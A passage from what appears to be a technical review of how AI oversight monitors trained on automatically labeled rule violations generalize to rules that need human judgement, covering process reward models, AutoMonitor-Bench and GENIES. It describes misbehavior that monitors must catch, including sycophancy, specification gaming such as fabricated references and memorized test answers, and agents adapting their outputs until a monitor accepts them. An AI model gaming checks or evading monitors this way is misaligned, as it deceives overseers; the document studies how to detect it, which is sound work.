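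A small λ can also be misleading, because the bound limits the overall error, not the miss rate. Suppose that agents break each rule in 1% of conversations, but never both rules in the same one. The rules then disagree on only 2% of conversations, so λ is at most 0.02. A monitor that is perfect on the authorization rule would still miss every case of pressure.

### When the monitor reads the rule

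A rule-reading monitor avoids this conflict. One function can label every pair of rule and trace correctly, so λ can be zero.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which the same input has different correct labels in different domains. It compares the best classifier that sees only the input with the best one that also sees a description of the domain. Let γ be the smallest gap in probability between the most probable label and the second most probable, and let η be the probability that two randomly drawn descriptions require different labels for the same input. Ignoring the description then adds at least γη/2 to the error.

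In the bank's case, the description is the text of the rule. Every verdict is certain, so γ is 1. If both rules come up equally often, two random draws pick different rules half the time, so η is 0.15 and the guaranteed loss is 0.075. The two errors add up to 0.30, so the actual loss is their average, 0.15, which is twice the guaranteed loss.

The gains in their experiments vary widely. Giving a model 20 other reviews by the same person raised its accuracy at predicting new Amazon reviewers' star ratings from 72.2% to 73.4%. In a second test, a model predicted how individual annotators had rated the sentiment of a sentence, and adding a profile of the annotator raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. This larger gain may be misleading, because the profile's twelve fields are enough to single out many individuals. If the same annotators appear in training and testing, the model may have learned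 their personal habits.

The theorem also compares the best possible classifiers, so it does not show that training on some rules produces a classifier that handles a new one. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, adding the rule's text moves the difficulty from λ to d. Every source pair contains a checkable rule and every target pair contains the pressure rule, so the two sets do not overlap. A class as flexible as large language models plausibly contains two monitors that agree on every source pair and disagree on every target pair. In that case ½d is 1 and the bound is useless. The bound can be informative only if training cannot change how the monitor treats one rule without changing how it treats the other. The shared skills of reading a trace and comparing it with a rule might create such a link, but the theory cannot be used to determine how strong that link would be.

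### Why the number of rules matters

The bank can use more than one source. In domain generalization, a model trains on labeled data from several domains and is then used on a new domain, with no data from that domain in its training. If each checkable rule counts as a domain, training a monitor on thirty of them and using it on the pressure rule is an example of domain generalization.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) presents a theory of learning from many tasks. Baxter assumes a probability distribution over tasks, called the environment. The learner draws n tasks from the environment, gets m labeled examples of each, and uses them to choose a set of candidate solutions, such as all classifiers that use a certain group of features. A good set is small enough to make later learning easy but still contains a good solution to most tasks in the environment.

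Baxter's Theorem 2 guarantees that a set of hypotheses that works on the training tasks will also work on average on new tasks from the same environment, within a tolerance ε. The guarantee requires both the number of tasks, n, and the number of examples per task, m, to be large enough. A learner with 100,000 examples of one task learns a lot about that task but almost nothing about what the tasks have in common. Spreading the same number of labels over 100 tasks is far more useful for learning a new one. An oracle makes it easy to increase m, but somebody usually has to write the rules that increase n.

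A bank has too few rules to meet the theorem's conditions at a useful tolerance. One condition is that n must be at least 64/ε², or 6,400 tasks for a tolerance of 0.1. With thirty rules, the smallest possible tolerance is 1.46, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. These are worst-case figures, and real learners can do much better. Baxter describes an experiment in which he and Peter Bartlett trained a similarity measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

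Variety matters because the guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment. If the bank generated a thousand rules by changing the limit on transfers, the theorem would apply only to other transfer limits. Adding rules about repeated offers, the order of disclosures and the wording of refusals would broaden the environment, but it would still contain only rules that a program can check. The pressure rule would therefore have zero probability of being drawn, however many rules the bank wrote. Extending the guarantee to the pressure rule requires a separate assumption that checkable and uncheckable rules are similar in the ways that matter.

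Even within the environment, the guarantee covers only the average error across tasks. If the best solution in the learned set has an average error of 0.05 on new tasks, as many as one new task in ten could have an error of 0.5.

Baxter's learner also gets labeled examples of each new task, which it needs to pick a solution from the set. A monitor that has seen no labels for the pressure rule must rely on the rule's text instead, and Baxter's theorems do not cover that case.

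If the bank does pay people to label some conversations for pressure, it has to decide how much weight to give those labels relative to the oracle's. Ben-David and colleagues derive the best mixture from their bound. In a case modeled on their review classifier, with 1,600 word features, that mixture gave the source data no weight once there were about 3,130 target labels, even if the source data were unlimited. The threshold exists because source data from a different problem introduce an error that more source data cannot remove. That reason applies generally, though the threshold would be different for a language model.

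### Special methods and plain training

During the 2010s, researchers proposed dozens of training methods for domain generalization. Many push a model towards features that behave the same way in every training domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight such methods with plain training, which pools the data from all domains and minimizes the average error. They built a test suite called DomainBed from seven image collections and trained 45,900 networks. On unseen domains, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best of the eight methods averaged 67.2%.

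In six of the seven collections, the domain changes what the images look like but not which label is correct. For example, a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch. In the seventh, a set of handwritten digits called Colored MNIST, the link between color and label varies by domain. Every method scored about 52% on it, close to chance. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used labels from the test domain to choose the training settings, a method called invariant risk minimization reached 70.2%, against 58.5% for plain training. So this method helped where the labeling changed, but only with labels that a bank would not have for the pressure rule.

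Later comparisons mostly agree. Zhu and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which better-tuned plain training beat all recent special methods on DomainBed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine signals such as video, sound and text. In sentiment analysis, the best special method scored 66.6% and plain training 65.6%. Diagnosing motor faults was an exception. The best special method scored 78.2% there and plain training 69.9%, though a model trained directly on the target conditions reached 99.9%. The rankings also changed from task to task, and one method that was among the best on kitchen videos came last on the motors, behind plain training.

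Zhu and colleagues suggest that plain training does well because, on the usual image collections, a single classifier is right in every domain, so even a perfect description of the domain would not help. Results on these collections therefore help predict how a monitor will handle new traces or new wording under the same rule. They are much less informative about a new rule, which can change the correct verdict on the same trace. For a new rule, the theory supports giving the monitor the rule's text rather than searching for features that predict a violation under every rule.

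### Bounds for learned verifiers

Some recent theory deals directly with models that check reasoning. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, analyze verifiers that read a solution in ordinary language and find the first faulty step. If one verifier in a finite class is perfect, the number of labeled solutions that suffices for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is

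(1/ε) · (ln(number of verifiers) + ln(1/δ)).

For a million candidate verifiers, an error of 5% and a probability of 99%, this comes to 369 solutions. The guarantee holds only for solutions from the training distribution. A language model that keeps revising a rejected step until the verifier accepts it soon produces solutions outside that distribution, and an agent that adapts to its monitor would do the same.

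Balcan and colleagues therefore also study verifiers that, on most problems, accept no faulty solution at all. This guarantee holds however the solutions change, but the problems must still come from the training distribution. It can also require many more examples. If the learner sees only one random correct solution per problem, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers instead of the logarithm of that number. Neither guarantee covers a monitor applied to a new rule, because the new rule is a new kind of problem.

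Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to cover exactly this step. Their subject is process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning as correct or incorrect. They want to explain FoVer, an experiment in which such models trained on labels from a solver and a proof checker and then improved on ordinary-language reasoning. Their bounds are PAC-Bayesian, which means that they grow with the distance between the trained model and a starting point fixed before training. The change of domain enters through a lemma:

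|source error − target error| ≤ D + 2D · L

L measures how sharply the model's score can change with its input. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of source and target steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of steps. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Formal logic and ordinary English hardly overlap. If a classifier mislabels only 1% of each, D is at least 0.98. The lemma then allows the two error rates to differ by 98 percentage points or more, which is practically no restriction. Rahman and Alsharari's table lists values of D only from 0.05 to 0.30, and its figures do not fit their formula. At D = 0.30 the table gives a bound of 0.252, although the D term alone should make it at least 0.30.

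Their formula for the number of training examples m is, up to a constant C,

m ≥ C · (KL + log(4√m/δ)) / (ε − Δ − D − 2D · L)²

KL is the distance from the starting point, ε is the tolerated gap between training error and target error, and Δ is the oracle's error rate. Within the formula's stated range, a more accurate oracle reduces the number of examples required. For example, if ε is 0.30 and the two D terms add up to 0.20, lowering Δ from 0.05 to 0 raises the bracket from 0.05 to 0.10 and cuts the required number of examples to about a quarter. The formula can seem to do the opposite, partly because the paper calls Δ the "formal verification accuracy" while defining it as the probability of a wrong label. A better oracle would increase the requirement only if ε were smaller than the terms subtracted from it, because squaring makes the negative bracket positive. Rahman and Alsharari exclude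 that case, but when D is close to 1, this rules out every useful value of ε.

A more basic problem is that D compares the steps but not their correct labels. In the bank's example, both rules apply to the same conversations, so D is zero and the lemma would give the monitor the same error under both. Its actual errors are 0 and 0.30. Theorem 1 of Ben-David and colleagues gives a bound that uses a similar distance and includes a separate term for the difference between the two labeling functions. VeriBound's lemma has no such term. The omission may be harmless for process reward models, since a "correct step" means much the same in logic as in arithmetic. But for a monitor trained on the transfer rule and used on the pressure rule, the difference in labels is the main obstacle.

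## Experiments: from solver and proof-checker labels to ordinary-language reasoning

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, ran the closest existing test of whether training on formal labels carries over to informal cases. Theirs is the result that Rahman and Alsharari tried to explain. They trained language models to judge steps in formal logic and formal proofs, using labels from a solver and a proof checker, and then tested the models on reasoning in ordinary English. Their method, FoVer, made the models much better at finding errors in written mathematics. On tasks less like the training data, one base model improved clearly and the other hardly at all.

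### Process reward models and their labels

Developers use a process reward model's step scores to choose among several solutions or to reward a model during training. Viewed as a monitor, a process reward model has one fixed rule, that every step must be sound.

Labeling individual steps is expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRM800K, the best-known human-labeled collection, needed about 800,000 step labels to cover 12,000 mathematics problems. People also disagree about which steps are wrong. For ProcessBench, a test set in which experts marked the first error in each solution, researchers discarded 30% of the annotated solutions because the annotators agreed too little.

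Math-Shepherd, a common automatic method, scores a step by having a language model continue the solution from it several times. If six of eight continuations reach the known right answer, the step scores 0.75. This takes many model calls per step and gives noisy labels, because a continuation can correct a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one. It also requires a known answer, which a conversation with a bank customer doesn't have.

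Rahman and colleagues withheld the known answer and had a model check each solution 16 times, taking the majority verdict on each step. On 788 steps that they labeled by hand, the majority verdict matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Models trained on the majority labels did slightly better on ProcessBench than models trained on labels from a checker that was given the right answer. That checker tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right. But voting cannot remove a mistake that the model makes in most of its 16 checks, whereas a formal oracle's verdict does not depend on a model's judgment.

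### How Z3 and Isabelle label a step

Take a small example from Kamoi and colleagues. The given facts are A → B ("if A, then B"), B → C and A, and the task is to decide whether C follows. A language model offers two steps:

1. A → B and A, therefore B.
2. B and A → B, therefore C.

A program checks a step by giving the solver Z3 the step's premises and the negation of its conclusion. If these cannot all be true together, the conclusion follows from the premises. Z3 treats A → B as ¬A ∨ B ("not A, or B").

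| Step | Formula | Can it be true? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (¬A ∨ B) ∧ A ∧ ¬B | no | correct |
| 2 | B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C | yes, if B is true and C is false | incorrect |

C follows from the given facts through B → C, but step 2 is wrong because it relies on A → B instead. The label therefore depends on whether the stated premises support the conclusion, and a model that only recognized true conclusions would mislabel this step.

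The proof checker Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To get a label for every step, Kamoi and colleagues ran it once per step, each time replacing all the other steps with "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof. The proofs concern school-level word problems that a language model had translated into formal statements, sometimes badly. In one training example, the translated assumptions imply that a character called Simon is more than 2,000 years old. The proof silently replaces most of those years with 83, and Isabelle rejects that step. The bad translation does not make the label wrong, because the process reward model is given only the formal statement, not the original word problem.

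Both procedures check each step as if the earlier ones were right, so a step that follows correctly from a mistake counts as correct. This also limits which proofs they can handle. If a proof assumes A without justification and then concludes A, each step passes even though the proof establishes nothing. Kamoi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out logic problems whose solutions use temporary assumptions. Many rules for agents also require keeping track of earlier steps. For example, a transfer can look fine on its own but break the authorization rule because a required earlier step never happened.

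### The training data

The training set, FoVer-40K, contains 40,000 labeled steps, half of them errors. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each generated 10,000 formal logic steps, which Z3 labeled. Isabelle labeled the other 20,000, which come from formal proofs that Qwen generated. The models made these errors themselves, whereas some earlier datasets contain mistakes that researchers inserted.

Kamoi and colleagues then trained each of the two models for one pass over the data to answer "correct" or "incorrect" after a step. The step's score is the probability the model gives to "correct" when only these two answers are allowed. Training took about an hour on four graphics processors, and Z3 labeled its half of the data in less than ten minutes.

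Kamoi and colleagues did use ordinary-language tasks to choose the learning rate. They tried four rates and kept the one that worked best on three such tasks with known answers. None of the three was a test task, but a bank would need some human-labeled conversations to choose a learning rate this way for the pressure rule.

### Finding errors in written mathematics

The most direct test used ProcessBench, which contains human-labeled solutions in ordinary mathematical prose. The table gives AUROC in percent, so 50 is chance level.

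| Source of the problems | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 70.0 | 81.2 | 75.5 | 86.6 |
| MATH (competition) | 67.4 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 88.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 68.3 | 75.5 | 76.2 | 84.0 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 63.9 | 76.3 | 73.6 | 84.5 |
| Average | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |

All eight gains over the untrained models are statistically significant. They extend to olympiad problems, although the formal proofs in the training data were about grade-school arithmetic. Each model gained 9.9 points on average, even though Qwen started 8.5 points higher.

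This is the middle-sized jump, to the same rule in ordinary language. The result makes it much more plausible that a monitor trained on database entries could recognize an approval in a chat message.

### Choosing among seven answers on unlike tasks

For other subjects, Kamoi and colleagues used an indirect test called Best-of-7. A language model writes seven solutions to a question, the process reward model scores every step, and each solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The test measures how often the top-scoring solution has the right answer. The process reward model can affect the result only when some of the seven solutions are right and others are wrong.

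On English logic and mathematics problems, the average gains were between 1.4 and 2.4 points. Results on tasks further from the training data were more uneven:

| Task | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Exam questions without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Puzzles about times, swapped objects and word order | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

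Language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Llama's gains on this task and on the puzzles are significant, but none of Qwen's changes in the table are. Qwen's scores for language inference are identical because a small loss on one benchmark offsets an equal gain on the other.

Human labels did not transfer better than formal labels, so the weak transfer is not specific to formal labels. A Qwen-family model trained on the human-labeled PRM800K dataset scored 56.4 on language inference and 67.1 on the puzzles, both below untrained Qwen.

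### Ablations and stronger base models

To see which data mattered, Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama on each formal task separately. Its average score over five benchmarks was 75.3 before this training, 79.4 after training on logic alone, 80.4 after proofs alone and 80.8 after both together. On the English benchmark closest to each formal task, the model trained on both did worse than the model trained on that task alone. For example, on LogicNLI, a set of logic problems in English, the logic-only model scored 46.0 and the model trained on both scored 41.2. The model trained on both did best on the three less similar benchmarks. This fits Baxter's theory, in which more varied training tasks help with new ones, though two tasks are very few.

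The amount of data mattered less. Training on a random 10,000 steps worked about as well as training on all 40,000. One possible reason is that the models could already judge many of the steps and mainly had to learn to express that judgement as "correct" or "incorrect". If so, a bank would gain little by having its oracle label another million transfers.

Kamoi and colleagues also trained a newer and stronger model, Qwen 3 4B. The next table shows the average Best-of-7 score on the same five benchmarks. The row for Qwen 2.5 7B is an average of its separately reported results.

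| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 | 80.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 86.5 | 87.2 |

The gain shrinks as the base model improves, perhaps partly because the stronger models had less room to improve. Qwen 3 already scored between 87 and 96 on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, LogicNLI, it rose from 66.4 to 70.0, a larger gain than Llama's two points. LogicNLI is also the benchmark closest to the formal logic in the training data. Gains on tasks similar to the training data may therefore persist with a better base model, while gains on dissimilar tasks were large only for the weakest of the three models. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only three models, none near the current frontier.

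### Why the labels carried over

Earlier researchers had trained language models to write formal proofs and found that this did little to improve the models' reasoning in English. Kamoi and colleagues attribute FoVer's better results to its fixed output format. A process reward model outputs "correct" or "incorrect" whether the input is a formula or a paragraph, so training on formulas is less likely to disrupt its behavior on English text.

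This plausibly explains why the training did no damage, but not why the verdicts became more accurate. A monitor for the pressure rule would also give one of two answers, but that alone would not help it recognize pressure.

More importantly, the prompts in training and testing use the same rule, that a step must be "logically valid and mathematically sound". The symbols become sentences, and the subject changes from Simon's age to somebody's free afternoon. The experiment shows that a model can learn this rule from formal examples and apply it to informal ones. It does not test a different rule, such as whether an explanation is condescending.

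The exam questions come closest to a change of rule. A step in a history answer can be logical but wrong because of an incorrect date, and training on labels from Z3 or Isabelle doesn't teach history. Llama's score on these questions fell by two points and Qwen's rose by 2.4. Neither change is significant, so the results are little help in judging whether the training harms knowledge that the oracle can't check.

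### Stricter than necessary

Kamoi and colleagues describe a case where the training made a model worse. The problem asks for an integer x such that 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9. A solution correctly reaches 189 < 45x < 245, divides by 45 and writes 4.2 < x < 5.44. The exact upper limit is 5.444…, but the rounding doesn't change the answer, which is 5. The untrained Llama gave this step a score of 1.00, and the trained one gave it 0.68.

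A formal oracle rejects a rounded number just as it rejects a wrong one, so a model trained on its labels may learn to penalize harmless imprecision as well as real errors. A bank's monitor could likewise flag an approval because it misspells the supplier's name. If all scores fell by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold would rise.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

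In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) worked with the same two model families. They started from correct chains of formal logic, inserted an error at a chosen step and recomputed everything after it. For most types of error, a symbolic prover confirmed that the altered step did not follow from the earlier ones. They then translated both versions into English so that their models did not have to learn from formulas.

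In a test with eight candidate solutions, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 52.8 to 59.1 for Llama and from 56.7 to 61.5 for Qwen. Qwen's gain was clearer than in FoVer, which used a similar set of tasks. However, a public version of Qwen adapted to mathematics reached 61.0 without the new data.

Transfer to mathematics was weak. On ProcessBench, Llama's F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. This F1 combines accuracy on flawed solutions, where the model has to find the first error, with accuracy on flawless ones. Untrained Llama had an AUROC of 67.4 in the FoVer experiment, so it could already distinguish good steps from bad ones to some extent. Its low initial F1 therefore probably reflects trouble with thresholds or with locating the first error, and some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer.

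*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) also trains on ordinary prose, but the errors are genuine. Claude models wrote proofs in which every English sentence came with a line for the proof checker Lean. If Lean rejected a line, the matching sentence and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps. The trained models receive only the English and, unlike FoVer's, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

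Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen 3 models of three sizes. The table shows scores before and after training:

| Test | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proofs from the same pipeline | 22.7 → 54.0 | 48.2 → 74.7 | 45.7 → 75.0 |
| Olympiad proofs graded by people | 48.4 → 58.4 | 53.8 → 66.4 | 58.4 → 67.2 |
| ProcessBench | 3.2 → 34.9 | 74.3 → 74.9 | 79.5 → 79.3 |

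The smallest model's gains are inflated because, before training, it often failed to give an answer in the required format. The two larger models improved considerably on proofs from the same pipeline and on the human-graded proofs, where only a fully correct proof counts as correct, but they did not improve on ProcessBench. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in the same way on human labels from PRM800K scored 83.0 on ProcessBench but only 57.0 on the olympiad proofs.

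Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the main reason is a difference in standards. In their data, a true but unjustified step is an error, whereas in ProcessBench a missing justification is an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. During a longer training run, the number of solutions in which the model flagged an error too early rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. The training data changed during the run, so this is not a clean test, but the rise is consistent with the over-strictness in FoVer. Even the rule "this step is correct" differs slightly between benchmarks, and the oracle's labels teach only one version of it.

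The labels may also make the monitor strict. Lean can reject a line on a technicality even when the English sentence is sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another language model review a sample without seeing the labels. The reviewer disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labeled incorrect. They then removed the types of error that were mostly technical. In the two largest types that remained, the reviewer still judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound. Because every step after a rejected one is also marked incorrect, one technicality can leave half a proof mislabeled.

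Four commercial models that received only instructions scored between 80.7 and 85.4 on the olympiad proofs, well above the trained 4-billion-parameter model's 66.4. A bank might therefore get a better monitor by paying for a stronger base model than by training a small one on oracle labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train the strongest models, so it is unknown whether such training would still improve them.

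Letting the model reason before it answers may also help with unfamiliar subjects. Khalifa (2026), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, reports that a model that does this outperformed ordinary classifiers trained on all of PRM800K by 8% on difficult science questions and 4.5% on programming. The reasoning model was trained on neither subject.

### Step checks as rewards

Other researchers use step checks to train the reasoning model itself rather than a monitor. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the model the full reward only if its answer is right and a prover accepts the formal version of every step. They note that the reasoning can still be unsound, because the formal versions may leave out part of it.

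In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) applied the idea to medicine. Reviewers of clinical trials follow official guidelines to judge whether a study's design could bias its results. They answer a fixed series of questions, such as how patients were assigned to treatments, and a decision tree turns the answers into a risk-of-bias rating. Rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for correct intermediate answers as well as for the final rating raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 87.9%. When a language model judged the steps instead, accuracy was 78.2%.

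However, the check is only partly formal. A program can apply the decision tree and compare answers, but a person or model has to read the study and decide which answers are right. Llama 3.1 405B did this for the training data, and people verified its annotations. A rule with a formal structure can therefore still depend on judgement at each step, as when a disclosure rule sets a fixed deadline but does not define "material".

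In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used solvers to reward individual moves in Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. Adding these games to mathematics training raised a model's average on seven general reasoning benchmarks from 49.3 to 52.8. Adding the same games but rewarding only wins raised it to 51.3, so the step rewards account for less than half of the gain. For τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, they had no solver that could determine the right action, so they used an expert language model instead.

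## Experiments: monitors trained on easily labeled violations and tested on others

The experiments with solvers and proof checkers changed only the language, not the rule. A monitor for the pressure rule would also have to recognize a different kind of violation. Yang and colleagues tested this harder step in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They trained a small language model on easily labeled violations, then tested it on the same kinds and on one that human reviewers had to label. Training eliminated almost all misses on insecure code. But a monitor trained on all the easy kinds missed more of the reviewer-labeled violations in code than the untrained model did.

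### Three kinds of misbehavior and their labels

The test set contains 3,010 cases, each with a request and a response. Half of the responses contain misbehavior, and each of these has a harmless counterpart for the same task.

Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases) are either answers to harmful requests or insecure code, such as a web page that displays whatever a user types, which lets an attacker insert a script. In the sycophancy cases (962), the request contains a hint at a wrong answer, such as "I am certain that the answer is D", and the response gives that answer. Specification gaming (876) means satisfying a check without doing the task. For example, one request is for a memo with three academic references and includes a mention that the checker does not verify whether they are real. The references in the response are made up.

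| Kind | Where the label comes from | Could a program have given it? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | An existing collection with a secure and an insecure solution to each task | In part |
| Harmful answers | People's preferences between two answers | No |
| Sycophancy | The model was right without the hint and gave the hinted wrong answer with it | Yes |
| Specification gaming | Agreement between two reviewers | No |

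To label sycophancy, a program only has to compare two answers with the known right one. The insecure code data came with labels, so nobody had to judge it, but a program that inspected new code would find only some of the flaws. Specification gaming needed the most judgement. Yang and colleagues first compared each response with the expected answer, and two doctoral students then had to agree that the response was written to appear successful at the expense of the task.

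The training set has 153,581 samples: about 23,000 of code, 19,500 answers to possibly harmful requests and 111,000 sycophancy cases. It contains no specification gaming, so that serves as the unseen kind of misbehavior. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for one pass over the whole set and, in separate runs, over each part. Under the benchmark's basic prompt, the monitor judges whether a response shows "misbehavior" without being given a rule, so these are fixed-rule monitors.

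### What the training changed

Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate:

| Training data | Insecure code | Sycophancy in questions | Gaming in code | Gaming in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.05 | 0.49 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| Insecure code | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.57 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.47 / 0.00 |
| Harmful answers | 0.51 / 0.24 | 0.63 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.11 | 0.29 / 0.03 |
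| Sycophancy in questions | 0.21 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.66 | 0.07 / 0.89 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
| Everything | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.70 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.02 |

Training on insecure code made the monitor almost perfect at detecting insecure code, but raised its miss rate on gaming in code from 0.49 to 0.86, although the two kinds of response look similar. The monitor had learned to detect security flaws, and a program that returns memorized answers to known tests may not have any.

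The monitor trained on sycophancy in questions missed very few violations of any kind, but only because it flagged most responses. Its false alarm rates ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across the six test sets, two of which the table omits. Even on sycophancy, it flagged two thirds of the harmless answers. The training data did not pair each violation with a harmless response, and a surplus of violations in the part used for this monitor would produce the same pattern.

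After training on everything, the monitor had a miss rate of 0.70 on gaming in code, which Yang and colleagues count as a failure to generalize. But its false alarm rate on the same cases fell from 0.35 to 0.07. Half of the cases are violations, so accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates. It rose from 58% to 61.5% on gaming in code and from 78% to 81.5% on gaming in questions. With only 298 cases of gaming in code, a difference of a few points could be chance. The training seems to have made the monitor less likely to flag anything unfamiliar without making it worse at telling gaming from honest work. Comparing AUROC before and after training would settle this, but Yang and colleagues measured only the two error rates.

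The monitor trained on insecure code looks worse by this measure. Its accuracy on gaming in code was 54%, four points below the base model's.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B. Training on insecure code again roughly doubled the miss rate on gaming in code, from 0.43 to 0.90. But training on sycophancy in questions now cut the miss rate on gaming in questions from 0.37 to 0.12, while false alarms rose only from 0.13 to 0.21. This is the study's best example of how training on labels a program could assign can improve verdicts that require judgement. After the same training, the smaller model's accuracy on this test fell by about ten points.

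Training on harmful answers gave more consistent results, raising accuracy on both gaming tests in both models by 6 to 13 points. Training on everything raised it by 3.5 to 6 points. The harmfulness labels are the only ones in the training data that rest on human judgement of the response. One possible explanation is that people comparing two answers react to many kinds of fault, while each of the other labels reflects only one. The study was not designed to test this, and part of the gain might disappear with a better threshold for the base model.

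### What the error rates mean when violations are rare

Half of the benchmark's cases are violations, but in deployment the share is usually far smaller. Suppose a bank's agent breaks a rule in 1% of 10,000 conversations, so that there are 100 violations and 9,900 harmless conversations. A monitor with a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 64%, close to those of the smaller sycophancy-trained monitor on questions, would catch 95 violations. It would also flag 0.64 × 9,900 = 6,336 harmless conversations. The share of flags that are right is then

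95 / (95 + 6,336) ≈ 1.5%.

Reviewers would read about 68 flagged conversations for each real violation. If they picked conversations at random, they would need to read 100, so the monitor saves them only a third of the work.

The same calculation for some of the measured rates gives:

| Monitor | Tested on | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on insecure code | Insecure code | 100 | 297 | 25% |
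| Trained on insecure code | Gaming in code | 14 | 594 | 2.3% |
| Base model | Gaming in questions | 67 | 1,089 | 5.8% |
| Trained on everything | Gaming in questions | 65 | 198 | 25% |

The last two rows show that training on everything made the monitor miss two more violations out of 67 but removed more than four fifths of the false alarms, on a kind of misbehavior that was not in the training data. For a bank with a small review team, this would be a considerable improvement despite the higher miss rate. The published rates have only two decimals, so the 25% in the last row could be anything from 21% to 30%.

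Prompting cannot easily do the same. When Yang and colleagues put labeled examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt, its overall miss rate fell from 0.36 to 0.18, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.32 to 0.48. Among the 22 untrained models they tested, those that missed fewer violations tended to raise more false alarms.

### GENIES: an earlier and broader test

Three years earlier, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) examined the same problem in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, with many more combinations of source and target. Nobody can directly measure how a model does on cases that nobody can judge, so they built 69 pairs of tasks with known right answers for both tasks and treated success on these pairs as indirect evidence about those cases. They tested reward models, which read two responses to an instruction and pick the one that follows it better, so random guessing is right half the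 time.

Low accuracy on a new task can mean that the training did not carry over, or that the model could never do the task. To separate these, Clymer and colleagues define elicitation as

elicitation = S / T,

where S is the accuracy on the target after training on the source, and T is the best accuracy they could reach by training on the target itself. A second measure subtracts what the model could do without any training:

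differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

Z is the accuracy of simply choosing the response that the pretrained model finds more probable as text.

A model trained to judge solutions to Python problems shows why elicitation and differential elicitation are both useful. On questions about US history, it reached 84% accuracy and an elicitation of 0.87, so it used most of its ability there. It did badly on science questions in which the instruction asked for a wrong answer. Its accuracy was 42.4%, which is worse than random guessing, compared with 18.4% for choosing the more probable text and 95.2% after training on questions of that kind. Its elicitation was therefore only 0.45, but its differential elicitation of 0.25 shows that the Python training had helped a good deal.

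One weakness of T is that training on the target can teach the model a new skill. Clymer and colleagues suspect that this happened with some of the logic puzzles, which even a 7-billion-parameter model solved almost perfectly after such training. Low elicitation on those puzzles may mean that the model lacked the skill before it was trained on them.

### Text that resembles the internet

Some of the 69 pairs involve a large but neutral change, such as a new subject, harder problems or another language. Others test for a specific mistake. LLaMA-30B, the main model in the study, did well on most of the neutral changes but often failed the tests for specific mistakes. After training on ordinary instructions, it preferred a response that broke the instruction when the request mentioned a $100 reward for breaking it. It also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate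 ones, and it favored common human misconceptions.

In each of these mistakes, the model chose the response that would look more natural on the internet. Across all pairs, the trained model chose the response that followed the instructions 66% of the time and the more probable response 70% of the time. Its good results on unrelated subjects are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because the response that follows the instructions is usually also the more probable one.

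Clymer and colleagues checked whether the models had learned to use probability as a shortcut during training. If so, the models should have relied on it most after training on tasks where it worked best, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Another possibility is that models notice features such as helpfulness more readily because these are common in the pretraining data, but the evidence for that is also weak.

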